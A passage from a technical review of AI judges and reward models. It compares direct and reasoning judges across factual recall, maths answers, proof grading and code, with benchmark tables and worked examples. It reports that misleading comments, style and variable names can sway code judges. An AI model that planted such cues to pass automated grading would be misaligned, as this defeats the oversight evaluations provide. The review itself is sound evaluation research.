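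With only five categories, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in six. The correlation also concerns how much one kind of training helps, rather than how reasoning compares with no reasoning. A second comparison comes closer to that question, using a judge that Chen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it scores. Its lead over the fine-tuned judge rose from zero for office software to 4.5 points for entertainment, which had the highest share of reasoning pairs, and the fit was much tighter (R² = 0.95). The fine-tuned judge seems to be a direct judge, because its printed output gives the scores before the explanation. But the two judges were also trained differently, and either difference could explain the pattern.

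The label "needs reasoning" is also unreliable. It comes from a prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 10, where 5 or more meant yes. One printed pair offers x = 2 and x = 0 as solutions to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The rater gave the pair a 3, explaining that checking the solutions takes only basic arithmetic and that x = 2 is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20 instead of 0, and the only real solution is x = 4. The pair went into the "no reasoning needed" group, even though working through the arithmetic would have prevented the rater's mistake.

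### When the judge must recall a fact

Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helped little on knowledge questions, but they prompted models to reason, and most of those models had not been specially trained to do so. More recently, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using short factual questions, most of which need only one fact. Reasoning improved recall in all three models.

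Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler, and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. The content also mattered, because recalling related facts can lead the model to the one it needs. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one.

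The model may also misremember the related facts, which can raise e. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of rationales with no factual errors led to a correct answer, against 26.4% of those with at least one. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more factual errors and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared rationales for the same question and found that a smaller gap remained.

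Whether reasoning can recover a fact depends largely on whether the model has stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that preceded it. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. For facts that were not stored, it succeeded only 5–20% of the time.

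The judge's size therefore matters. Gemma 3 1B had stored 15% of these facts and the 27B version 77%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98%. The 59% case in the illustrative model is more likely with a small judge or an obscure subject than with a large judge and facts from an encyclopedia.

All these figures come from answering questions, which is probably harder than judging answers. Calderon and colleagues found that most models were worse at recalling a fact in the reverse direction. For example, naming the band that played its first show at a given club was harder than naming the club where a given band played its first show. But when the right answer appeared among several choices, the reverse questions were no harder. A judge also sees the candidate answers, so it may recognise a fact it could not have recalled. This would raise s for the direct judge and leave less for reasoning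 to add.

### When a policy or taste decides

Some verdicts depend on a rule that neither response contains. With the tattoo-gun request in RewardBench 2, a judge could reason at length about the risks of infection and the value of hobbies without discovering that the labellers wanted a refusal. If the prompt includes the rule, the judge can mostly derive the verdict by applying it to the text. This may be why a rubric helped more than thinking did on safety for the largest model Jayarao and colleagues tested. Without the rule, reasoning may still help the judge notice what the user is really requesting, but it may also lead the judge to replace the developer's policy with one it finds persuasive.

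When the verdict is a matter of taste, there may be no deciding fact. Then s and e are both close to zero, accuracy is roughly g, and reasoning helps only if it brings the judge's criteria closer to the labellers'. It could just as easily move them further away. A judge that has to give reasons may favour qualities that are easy to describe, such as structure and detail, over humour or rhythm.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps with judgments of taste. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges of responses that involve images as well as text. Thinking helped two judges with 8 billion parameters on both open-ended and reasoning tasks. Of two judges with about 30 billion, one showed no significant improvement, and the other improved on reasoning tasks but got slightly worse on open-ended ones. The thinking and non-thinking versions of that last judge were separate models, so training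 may account for some of the difference. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 81.8% accuracy on writing preferences for reward models that reason and 52.7% for scalar scorers, though the two groups differ in more than their reasoning.

### Reasoning can make scores less informative

When the judge scores each response instead of just picking a winner, reasoning has another drawback, which has little to do with the subject. Suppose a direct judge scores responses from 1 to 9. It puts a probability of 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on 8 for response A, and 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 6 for response B. The most likely score is 7 for both, but A wins on the mean, 7.4 to 6.6. If the judge first writes that each answer is good with minor gaps, it may put almost all the probability on 7 both times and lose the slight preference for A.

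Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect in GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge gave verdicts with and without first writing a brief explanation. With pointwise scoring on RewardBench, writing the explanation first reduced the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's scores from about 0.8 points to 0.5 on a nine-point scale, and GPT-4o's from 0.8 to 0.3.

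The lost spread contained useful information. Without an explanation, Llama's most likely scores were tied on 35% of pairs, yet the mean score still picked the right response in 69% of those ties. When the researchers used mean scores, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. These cases cover both pointwise scoring and a pairwise format in which the judge scores two responses together. When the judge only had to name the better response, the explanation helped overall, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Llama's results on RewardBench show the reversal:

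| Format for Llama 3.1 8B | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Pointwise, mean score | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Scoring both together, mean score | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Naming the better response, mean of the verdict probabilities | 74.2% | 68.6% |

The reversal is even sharper in RewardBench's Reasoning section, where the explanation lowered Llama's pointwise accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% but raised its accuracy at naming the better response from 64.6% to 78.3%. Since the pairs were the same, the four questions can't explain the difference. A small model may check little in a brief explanation, so s hardly rises and the loss of spread has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find it hard to compare two responses directly, and that an explanation helps them more than the loss of information hurts.

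Results from Sage, the consistency test described earlier, fit this reading. When Feng and colleagues told judges to give a verdict with no explanation, most became less consistent. On the hard pairs, Qwen3-30B became much less stable, but top models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

The narrowing also makes the probability a reasoning judge assigns to its verdict a poor measure of its confidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that write their reasoning before a verdict and found that the reasoning text already contains the decision, which the verdict token then copies. A probability of 0.99 on "A" therefore shows that this rationale favoured A, but a second rationale might favour B.

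Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per format, sampled one rationale each time, and used no models trained in long reasoning. A judge that really checks the work could gain more from a higher s than it loses from a smaller spread. Sampling several rationales and averaging their scores should restore some of the spread, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

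## Judging mathematical answers and proofs

In mathematics, a judge can usually derive the verdict from the text, but the amount of work depends on the task. Choosing between two final answers requires solving the problem correctly once, or sometimes only testing one well-chosen value. Finding the first wrong step requires checking every step before it. To grade a proof, the judge must also decide which gaps matter and how much credit an unfinished argument deserves.

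### Solving the problem and comparing answers

When a problem has a single correct answer, a judge can work as follows:

1. Solve the problem before reading either response.
2. Find the final answer in each response and put all the answers in the same form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal.
3. If only one response matches the judge's own answer, choose that response.
4. If both match, compare their steps.
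5. If neither matches, look for an error in all three solutions, starting with the judge's own.

Judges normally receive the problem and both responses in one prompt, so the first step requires a separate call to the model. The second step is harder than it sounds. Malik and colleagues took the maths prompts for RewardBench 2 from real users and found that rounding, units and long answers caused problems for exact-match checkers.

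Zhang and colleagues, in their study of the reasoning switch, print a JudgeBench pair that depends on the number of factors of 7 in 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7. One of the seven, 49, is 7 × 7 and contributes a second factor. Legendre's formula makes the same count:

⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

Response A has the correct answer, while response B undercounts the contribution of 49. The direct judge chose B because B's explanation was more detailed, and it justified this choice without doing the calculation. In its explanation, the reasoning judge applied the formula, got 8, found B's mistake and chose A.

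A judge can sometimes choose between two conflicting answers without a full solution, by testing a value on which they differ. RM-Bench, the test set by Liu and colleagues, has a pair of responses about the domain of f(x) = tan(arccos(x²)), the set of x values for which the function is defined. The right response gives every x from −1 to 1 except 0. The wrong one gives [−1, 1), which includes 0 and leaves out 1. At x = 0 the arccosine is π/2, where the tangent is undefined, so the second answer must be wrong.

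The longest version of the wrong response includes the fact that refutes it, arccos(0) = π/2, but then excludes x² = 1 instead of x² = 0. The answer is also inconsistent, because it keeps −1, whose square is 1. A judge that looks at tone and vocabulary would find nothing wrong.

### What a scalar scorer can detect without solving anything

A scalar scorer has no room to write out Legendre's formula. In its single pass it can register how long a solution is, how it is formatted, whether it ends in an answer, and probably some familiar mistakes. RM-Bench's short, long and formatted versions of each solution show how much scorers rely on style. GPT-4o wrote both solutions in every maths pair. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies on maths, in percent, where guessing would score 50:

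| Scalar scorer | Wrong solution has the fuller style | Same style | Right solution has the fuller style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 65.9 | 87.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.0 | 71.6 | 75.5 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 13.9 | 50.9 | 88.1 |

Skywork's scorer had the highest overall score on RM-Bench in 2024. It has some ability to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, beating chance by 16 points when the styles match. But style outweighs that ability, and when the wrong solution is more detailed, the scorer picks it seven times out of ten. The Tülu scorer was trained on votes from people comparing chatbots, and it seems to follow only style. The accuracy of InternLM2's scorer varies by less than nine points across the columns, so a scalar scorer can avoid depending this heavily on style. But it still picks the wrong solution more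 than a quarter of the time when the styles match.

A test set that contains such cues can make a scorer look far better than it is. Lambert and colleagues took the correct solutions for RewardBench's maths pairs from the reference answers in PRM800K, a dataset of solutions with a label on each step, and the wrong ones from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024) points out that people wrote the correct solutions, which are typically shorter and less detailed than the machine's. A scorer could therefore do well by always choosing the shorter solution. Accuracy on this set exceeds 95%.

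Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built a test set called RewardMATH to remove this cue. GPT-4 rewrote each correct solution so that all the solutions were machine-written. To pass an item, a reward model must score the correct solution above nine wrong ones. According to *AceMath*, most reward models score around 30% or lower. As on RewardBench 2, having to beat several wrong answers at once lowers the score. If the comparisons were independent, a model that won 95% of them would score only 63%, and a score of 30% would correspond to winning about 87%. That is still a decline, but a much smaller one than it appears from the raw scores.

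Kim and colleagues also found that a scorer with 1.4 billion parameters, one of the best on RewardBench, did worse on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-Reward came first on RewardMATH, as it did on the maths section of RM-Bench. Most language models that rated one solution at a time, apart from the GPT-4 family, scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating.

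The flaw in RewardBench might have the opposite effect on a judge whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The wrong solution is usually more detailed, and detail swayed the direct judge in the factors-of-7 case. Overcoming that preference for detail may explain part of the 19 to 21 points that small Qwen3 models gained on RewardBench's Reasoning section. It probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Zhang and colleagues also found large gains in maths on JudgeBench, where both responses in each pair come from the same model.

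RewardBench 2 avoids the problem in the same way as RewardMATH. Models wrote all four solutions to each maths problem, and Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand because even the best models labelled them unreliably. But the set has only 183 maths problems, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way.

### Finding the first wrong step

Two kinds of judge can locate an error inside a solution. A step scorer, known in the literature as a process reward model, is a scalar scorer that gives each step a number between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the solution so far. A critic is a reasoning judge that checks the steps in words. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a typical critic prompt, with instructions to read from the beginning, verify that each claim follows from the earlier ones, and stop at the first error and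 quote it.

Step scorers need a label for every step, and people are expensive. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the usual substitute. A language model continues the solution K times from a given step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one:

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

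These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer from a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. Suppose a step contains an arithmetic slip, and two of eight continuations fix it and reach the right answer. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step counts as correct. On a difficult problem, a correct step could get 0 from both formulas because none of the continuations reach the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey, between labels for a step's value and labels for its correctness.

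Step scorers also differ in the kind of mistake they tend to make. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found that three of them, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, tended to accept wrong steps, while two others tended to reject correct ones. Two of the five were trained on the same dataset, Math-Shepherd, but showed opposite tendencies, so the training data alone does not determine which mistake a scorer favors. A team that uses a step scorer to reject solutions should measure both error rates on its own problems.

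Critics have a small lead on this job, at least at 7 billion parameters. *R-PRM* (2025) trained a critic and compared it with step scorers of the same size on PRMBench, a test of step-level error detection:

| Judge | Type | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-PRM-7B | Critic | 55.2 | 71.2 | 76.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step scorer | 52.1 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
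| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Step scorer | 48.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 59.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 66.8 |

The critic beats the better step scorer by 1.3 points overall. Most of that lead comes from simplicity, which covers redundant steps and circular logic. On soundness, which is closer to what most people mean by an error, the two score almost the same. The two step scorers differ by 7.2 points, although they are the same size and come from the same model family. Training probably matters more here than whether the judge writes out its reasoning.

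### Grading whole proofs

Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs by six language models for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen experts marked them correct or incorrect and passed 43%. All the experts had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two experts graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs independently with probability p, then

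(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives p = 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because an expert had overlooked an error.

GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of proofs in single runs and 90.8% by majority vote. Two experts agree about as often, so by 2025 a strong reasoning judge was as reliable as a single expert on pass-or-fail verdicts. A small reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters, came close at 88.1% after reinforcement learning on the corpus.

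Partial credit is harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each matched to a deduction in the marking scheme. The result was 48 proofs with expert grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (Σ w × O) / (Σ w × E), where w = (i − j)² / 49

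O is how often one grader gave i points and the other gave j, and E is how often that would happen by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. Because the difference is squared, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Agreement among the experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme in its prompt. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. With both documents and a vote of 16, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.15 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.62 too few.

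These results are much worse than GPT-5's, but not directly comparable because the task is different. Here, the error is planted in an otherwise excellent solution, so nearly every surface cue suggests a pass. Pass-or-fail marking also hides disagreement over whether a proof deserves 1 point or 4. Forty-eight proofs are too few to rank the judges precisely. These models are also well behind the best of late 2026, so the figures may understate what a judge can do now.

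A judge that is given a reference solution has less to work out for itself. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* gave its judges a reference solution but no marking scheme. On 200 proofs, two cheap open-weight models were no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at pass-or-fail decisions, within a margin of 5 points. The same paper reports that *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than frontier ones without a reference. The two studies used different proofs, but the contrast suggests that a stronger model's advantage comes largely from working out the solution. The judge still has to be able to use the reference. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts without the extra documents, and Ospanov and colleagues found that such small models often failed to follow the reference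 solution.

The closest thing to a matched test of reasoning on proofs compares GPT-OSS-120B at different effort settings. Its agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. This improvement is more substantial than it looks because most proofs in the benchmark fail. The pass counts for the benchmark's other samples imply that 63 of these 200 proofs passed, so a judge that failed every proof would have scored 0.685. GPT-OSS-120B beat that score by only 3.5 points at minimal effort but by 15.5 points at the highest setting, so most of its skill as a grader depended on reasoning.

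Reasoning can influence a grade only if it comes before the grade. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which deals with research-level problems, includes a grading prompt whose output format puts the score before the detailed assessment. A model that fills in the fields in that order, without thinking beforehand, is a direct judge even though it also writes an assessment.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades by changing what the judge reasoned about. In their method, the model first writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7. It then rates the justifications for fairness over 16 rounds, mostly choosing those with high ratings or few ratings so far. Compared with the best majority vote, QWK rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't help with problems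 that lack one, which are the hardest to grade.

When avoiding false passes is important, several judges can vote. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* ran three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs. Human graders had failed about one in four of the proofs that the judges passed by majority vote. Requiring all three judges to agree cut this to about one in seven, but raised the share of good proofs rejected from 9% to 22%. Human graders had given 32 of the 45 remaining false passes a 4 or 5, close to the pass mark of 6. The judges could not give those grades, since they could only choose 0, 1, 6 or 7.

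Some disagreements are about grading standards. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the human on 22 and the judges on 18. Its decision typically depended on one technical point, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, has one rubric that follows ordinary course marking and another that lets a proof skip steps a specialist would find trivial. A judge that doesn't know which standard applies may give the wrong grade even if its reasoning is perfect.

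### Signs that a judge has not really checked

A judge can repeat the error it is supposed to find because the solution is in its prompt. If its rationale follows the solution line by line, the judge may accept each line because it resembles the one before. In the domain example, the judge might restate that x² cannot be 1 and move on. A rationale that keeps the solution's order and reuses its intermediate results without calculating anything new is a sign of copying. To test for this, a developer can hide the solution and ask the judge to solve the problem. If its new answer differs from the one it had accepted, it was probably copying.

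The risk is likely to be greatest when a model judges its own solution. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most models judged their own proofs less accurately. Related models may have a similar problem, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly less strict with proofs by DeepSeek R1 than with proofs by two models outside the DeepSeek family, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

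A judge that stops once the final answers match will accept right answers reached by wrong steps. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how common these are by grading the full solutions to problems that normally require only an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when the argument also had to be valid, and o3 lost almost 30%. Accepting flawed solutions may be harmless when a user only wants the answer, but it matters more when developers train a model on them, because the model then learns the bad steps too.

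Sometimes the judge can't solve the problem, even when its reasoning sounds confident. Its own answer may match neither response, or change from one run to the next.

### Difficulty relative to the judge's own ability

The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues reports that a language model's skill as a judge is closely related to its skill at solving problems, especially in maths and code. The illustrative model from the previous section shows why, if the judge solves each problem and compares answers. Let a be the probability that it solves the problem correctly. When it fails, let c be the probability that it makes the same mistake as the wrong response. If its answer matches neither response, it relies on surface cues, which are right with probability g. Then

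accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)g

With g at 0.6, a judge that used only surface cues would score 60%. These invented figures show what solving the problem first would do:

| Problems the judge can solve | Accuracy if it rarely shares the mistake (c = 0.3) | Accuracy if it often does (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 92% |
| 50% | 71% | 62% |
| 20% | 54% | 39% |

Solving the problem first is more accurate than relying on surface cues only if the judge can solve more than 31% of the problems when c is 0.3, or more than 47% when c is 0.6. Below those thresholds, reasoning makes the judge less accurate, because it confidently chooses the response that shares its mistake. A judge from the same family as the model that wrote the responses probably shares more of that model's mistakes, which raises c, so it must solve more of the problems before reasoning helps.

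Reasoning also helps little on easy problems, so its benefit should peak at intermediate difficulty, as it appeared to in the Qwen3 results on RewardBench. The evidence for this pattern in maths is mostly indirect, though the low scores without a reference in the study by Ospanov and colleagues are consistent with reasoning helping little on hard problems.

The formula is too pessimistic when checking is easier than solving, as in the domain example, where testing one value showed that the answer was wrong. Proofs can seldom be checked so easily. A developer can estimate *a* by having the judge solve a sample of the problems without seeing the responses, then marking its answers. If the judge gets most of them wrong, a reference solution will probably help more than a longer rationale, provided the judge can follow it.

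## Judging code without running it

Running a program on well-chosen inputs usually shows whether it works. A judge has to read the code instead when no tests exist, when its dependencies are not installed, or when there are too many programs to run.

A judge that reads code has to understand the specification, choose some inputs, work out what each program would return for them, and check the results against the specification. The choice of inputs matters most, because two programs may behave differently only in one rare case.

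### Two programs and an empty list

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, or None (Python's "no value") if the list is empty.

```python
# Program A
def largest(xs):
    best = None
    for x in xs:
        if best is None or x > best:
            best = x
    return best

# Program B
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
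    return best
```

A trace follows the value of `best` from its starting value through each step of the loop:

| Input | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 7, 5] | None, 3, 7, 7; returns 7 | 3, 3, 7, 7; returns 7 |
| [−4, −2] | None, −4, −2; returns −2 | −4, −4, −2; returns −2 |
| [ ] | The loop never runs; returns None | There is no first item; crashes |

The second input would catch a program that starts `best` at 0, a common mistake that neither program makes. The two programs differ only on the empty list, which the specification covers. If the task had guaranteed at least one number, both would be correct.

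Both programs are short and tidy. A scalar scorer may have learned that an unguarded `xs[0]` often causes crashes, in which case it would rank A higher without tracing anything. With a less familiar bug, it would have little basis for ranking the programs. A reasoning judge can write out the whole table, but it has to include the empty list. If it traced only [3, 7, 5], it would correctly find that both programs return 7, and would then probably choose between them on style.

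### Contest problems

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs based on programming-contest problems. In 2,103 code-generation pairs, the judge picks the working program. In 2,409 repair pairs, it also sees a broken program with its error message, and picks the fix that works. In 840 test-generation pairs, it sees two test cases, each an input with a claimed output, and picks the one with the correct output. The judges saw each pair in both orders. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, where guessing would score 50:

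| Judge | Type | Code generation | Repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | Scalar scorer | 54.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar scorer | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Short reasoning | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short reasoning | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Long reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Long reasoning | 74.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
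| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |

The models in the table that reason at length do much better, but no model was asked to judge without reasoning first. Jiang and colleagues call Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Coder "non-thinking", but the prompt told them to solve the problem themselves before comparing the programs. No model ran in both modes either, so some of the gap may come from newer training. The Qwen3 experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence that reasoning itself helps, and coding was among the domains that gained most.

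Test generation was the hardest task for most of these judges, probably because they have no program to trace. They have to work out the right output for each of two inputs from the specification alone.

Training a model specifically as a judge didn't help. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning judge trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, averaged 62.6% over the three tasks, against 67.7% for the original model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contains too little code.

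The benchmark counts a pair as hard if few of the top judges got it right. Those judges all reason at length, so the selection itself makes reasoning judges do badly on hard pairs. Qwen3-32B scored 47% on hard code-generation pairs and the small scalar scorer scored 51%, but this difference does not show that reasoning fails on hard problems.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the programs. When twelve of the judges were given only the code and its comments, they averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably in part because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The pairs also come only from problems that the model writing the programs sometimes fails, and stronger models fail on harder problems. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones should do better, but the programs they judge are improving too.

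Judging code looks easier on older benchmarks. With thinking on, the 4B model that Jayarao and colleagues tested scored 96% in RewardBench's Reasoning section, so it must have judged at least 92% of the section's coding pairs correctly. The larger Qwen3-8B scored only 71% on CodeJudgeBench's code generation task. JudgeBench has harder problems, but Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on it. RM-Bench's coding prompts are more useful for checking whether formatting sways a judge.

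### Changes to whole repositories

Professional programmers mostly edit existing projects. A patch is a set of such edits, and its effects may depend on code outside the patch. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that each require a patch to one of twelve Python projects, and a patch succeeds if it passes all of the task's designated tests.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 4,000 examples to predict whether a patch for these tasks would pass, once with a chain of thought and once without. Reasoning raised agreement with real test runs from 57.8% to 71.2%. The precision and recall of the paper's other judges imply that about 55% of the patches passed. If the comparison used the same patches, a judge that passed everything would have scored about 55%, only about 3 points below the version without reasoning.

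Although this judge's input included the tests and a reference patch, its best version, with 72 billion parameters, agreed with the actual test results only 77% of the time.

With enough training data, a direct judge can do better than the 57.8% figure suggests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the full record of a coding agent's work and output a single token, YES or NO. Using its scores to pick the best of 32 attempts raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%. When the model was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, its selections sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew. Performance kept improving up to about 25,000 examples. Some of the 13-point gain that Sun and colleagues measured may therefore reflect how little data their direct version had.

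In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) moved most of the reasoning ahead of the judging step. An agent explores the project and writes roughly ten weighted yes-or-no criteria for the task. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, then checks each patch against them. Across 7,291 patches from fifteen systems, a passing patch outscored a failing one for the same task 82.6% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. The rubric costs about 25 cents per task and each judgment about half a cent, so the average cost per patch falls as more patches are judged for the same task.

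Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting to medium used about ten times as many tokens and made the scores less repeatable, with the correlation between runs falling from 0.985 to 0.964. Gerek and colleagues did not test which setting was more accurate.

### What the tests behind the labels miss

All of SWE-bench Verified's labels came from unit tests, as did 84% of CodeJudgeBench's, with the rest coming from known outputs. If the tests for `largest` never included an empty list, program B would pass and be labeled correct.

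Gerek and colleagues describe a real case of this in Django, a web framework. The task was to stop a default sort order from affecting how a database query groups its rows. One patch passed every designated test even though it also removed the effect of sort orders the programmer had explicitly requested, which it should have kept. The judge detected this error and gave the patch 0.083, against 0.958 for the reference patch. But most of that gap came from other criteria, some of which were unfair or misjudged.

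Tests can also reject good code. Another Django task was to fix a crash caused by dates with an out-of-range year. Thirteen of fifteen patches used the project's existing error handling, but all fifteen failed because the tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which was not in the task description. A judge that accepted a reasonable fix would therefore be scored as less accurate.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% of them had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, since faulty tests are one reason a model fails. But when a judge's verdict differs from the test result, someone should read the task before counting the judge as wrong.

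### How code judges go wrong

A verdict that changes with the order of the programs is the easiest failure to detect. Swapping the programs changed accuracy on CodeJudgeBench by up to 14 points, and both RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second one. Reasoning can reduce this inconsistency. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, the 4B model gave the same verdict in both orders on 76.4% of Reasoning pairs with thinking off and 96.4% with thinking on.

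A judge may also misread what the code does. In a trace, one wrong value can make every later step wrong. A warning sign is when the judge writes that a program "handles edge cases" without naming an input, or names an input but never works out the output. A developer can check a trace by running the program on the same input. Sun and colleagues measured the practical effect of such errors by replacing the real output of an agent's commands with a model's predictions. The agent's success rate fell from 68.4% to 60.2% with their best predictor.

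Some errors can be found without tracing the code's execution. One patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, contained a badly indented line that stopped the library from loading. The judge in the study by Gerek and colleagues still gave the patch a score of 0.943, although a syntax checker would have caught the error.

Comments can sway a judge even when it reasons first. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked six models to reason step by step and judge whether individual programs were correct. Adding the comment "correct code" raised the share of correct Java programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 61.7% to 79.3%, but lowered the share of incorrect ones it rejected from 84.8% to 65.5%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than one point. A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's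 acceptance of correct Java programs by 26.7 points.

Telling the judges to write test cases first did not remove these biases. Moon and colleagues did not include a direct judge for comparison, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes a judge easier or harder to sway. Reasoning does seem to help with one related bias. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the wrong response with extra words, the 4B model's verdicts on Reasoning pairs stayed the same 95.1% of the time with thinking on and 88.3% with it off.

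Removing comments from code before judging it protects against misleading comments, but it also removes the useful information in accurate comments. In CodeJudgeBench, this lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%. Removing comments doesn't protect against other tricks, such as the random variable names that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept more incorrect programs.

Long runs are also hard to trace because the trace grows with the number of steps the program executes. Even `largest` would need a million loop steps for a list of a million numbers. The judge has to reason about the loop in general instead, and that reasoning is harder to check than a list of values. If a rationale traces two steps and then asserts that the rest work the same way, the judge may have missed a bug that appears only later.

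The wording of the request can also make a judge too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their requirements. The models rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. They gave their verdict before the explanation, so this result is not evidence against reasoning first. Asking for a fix probably suggested to the models that the code was broken.

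### Correct code and maintainable code

A third program for the same task has only one line in its body:

```python
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs, default=None)
```

The two programs return the same result for any list of ordinary numbers, including an empty one, so tracing them can't show which is better. Most maintainers would prefer the shorter one because it is easier to read and harder to break in later edits. That preference depends partly on the project's conventions and the programmer's taste.

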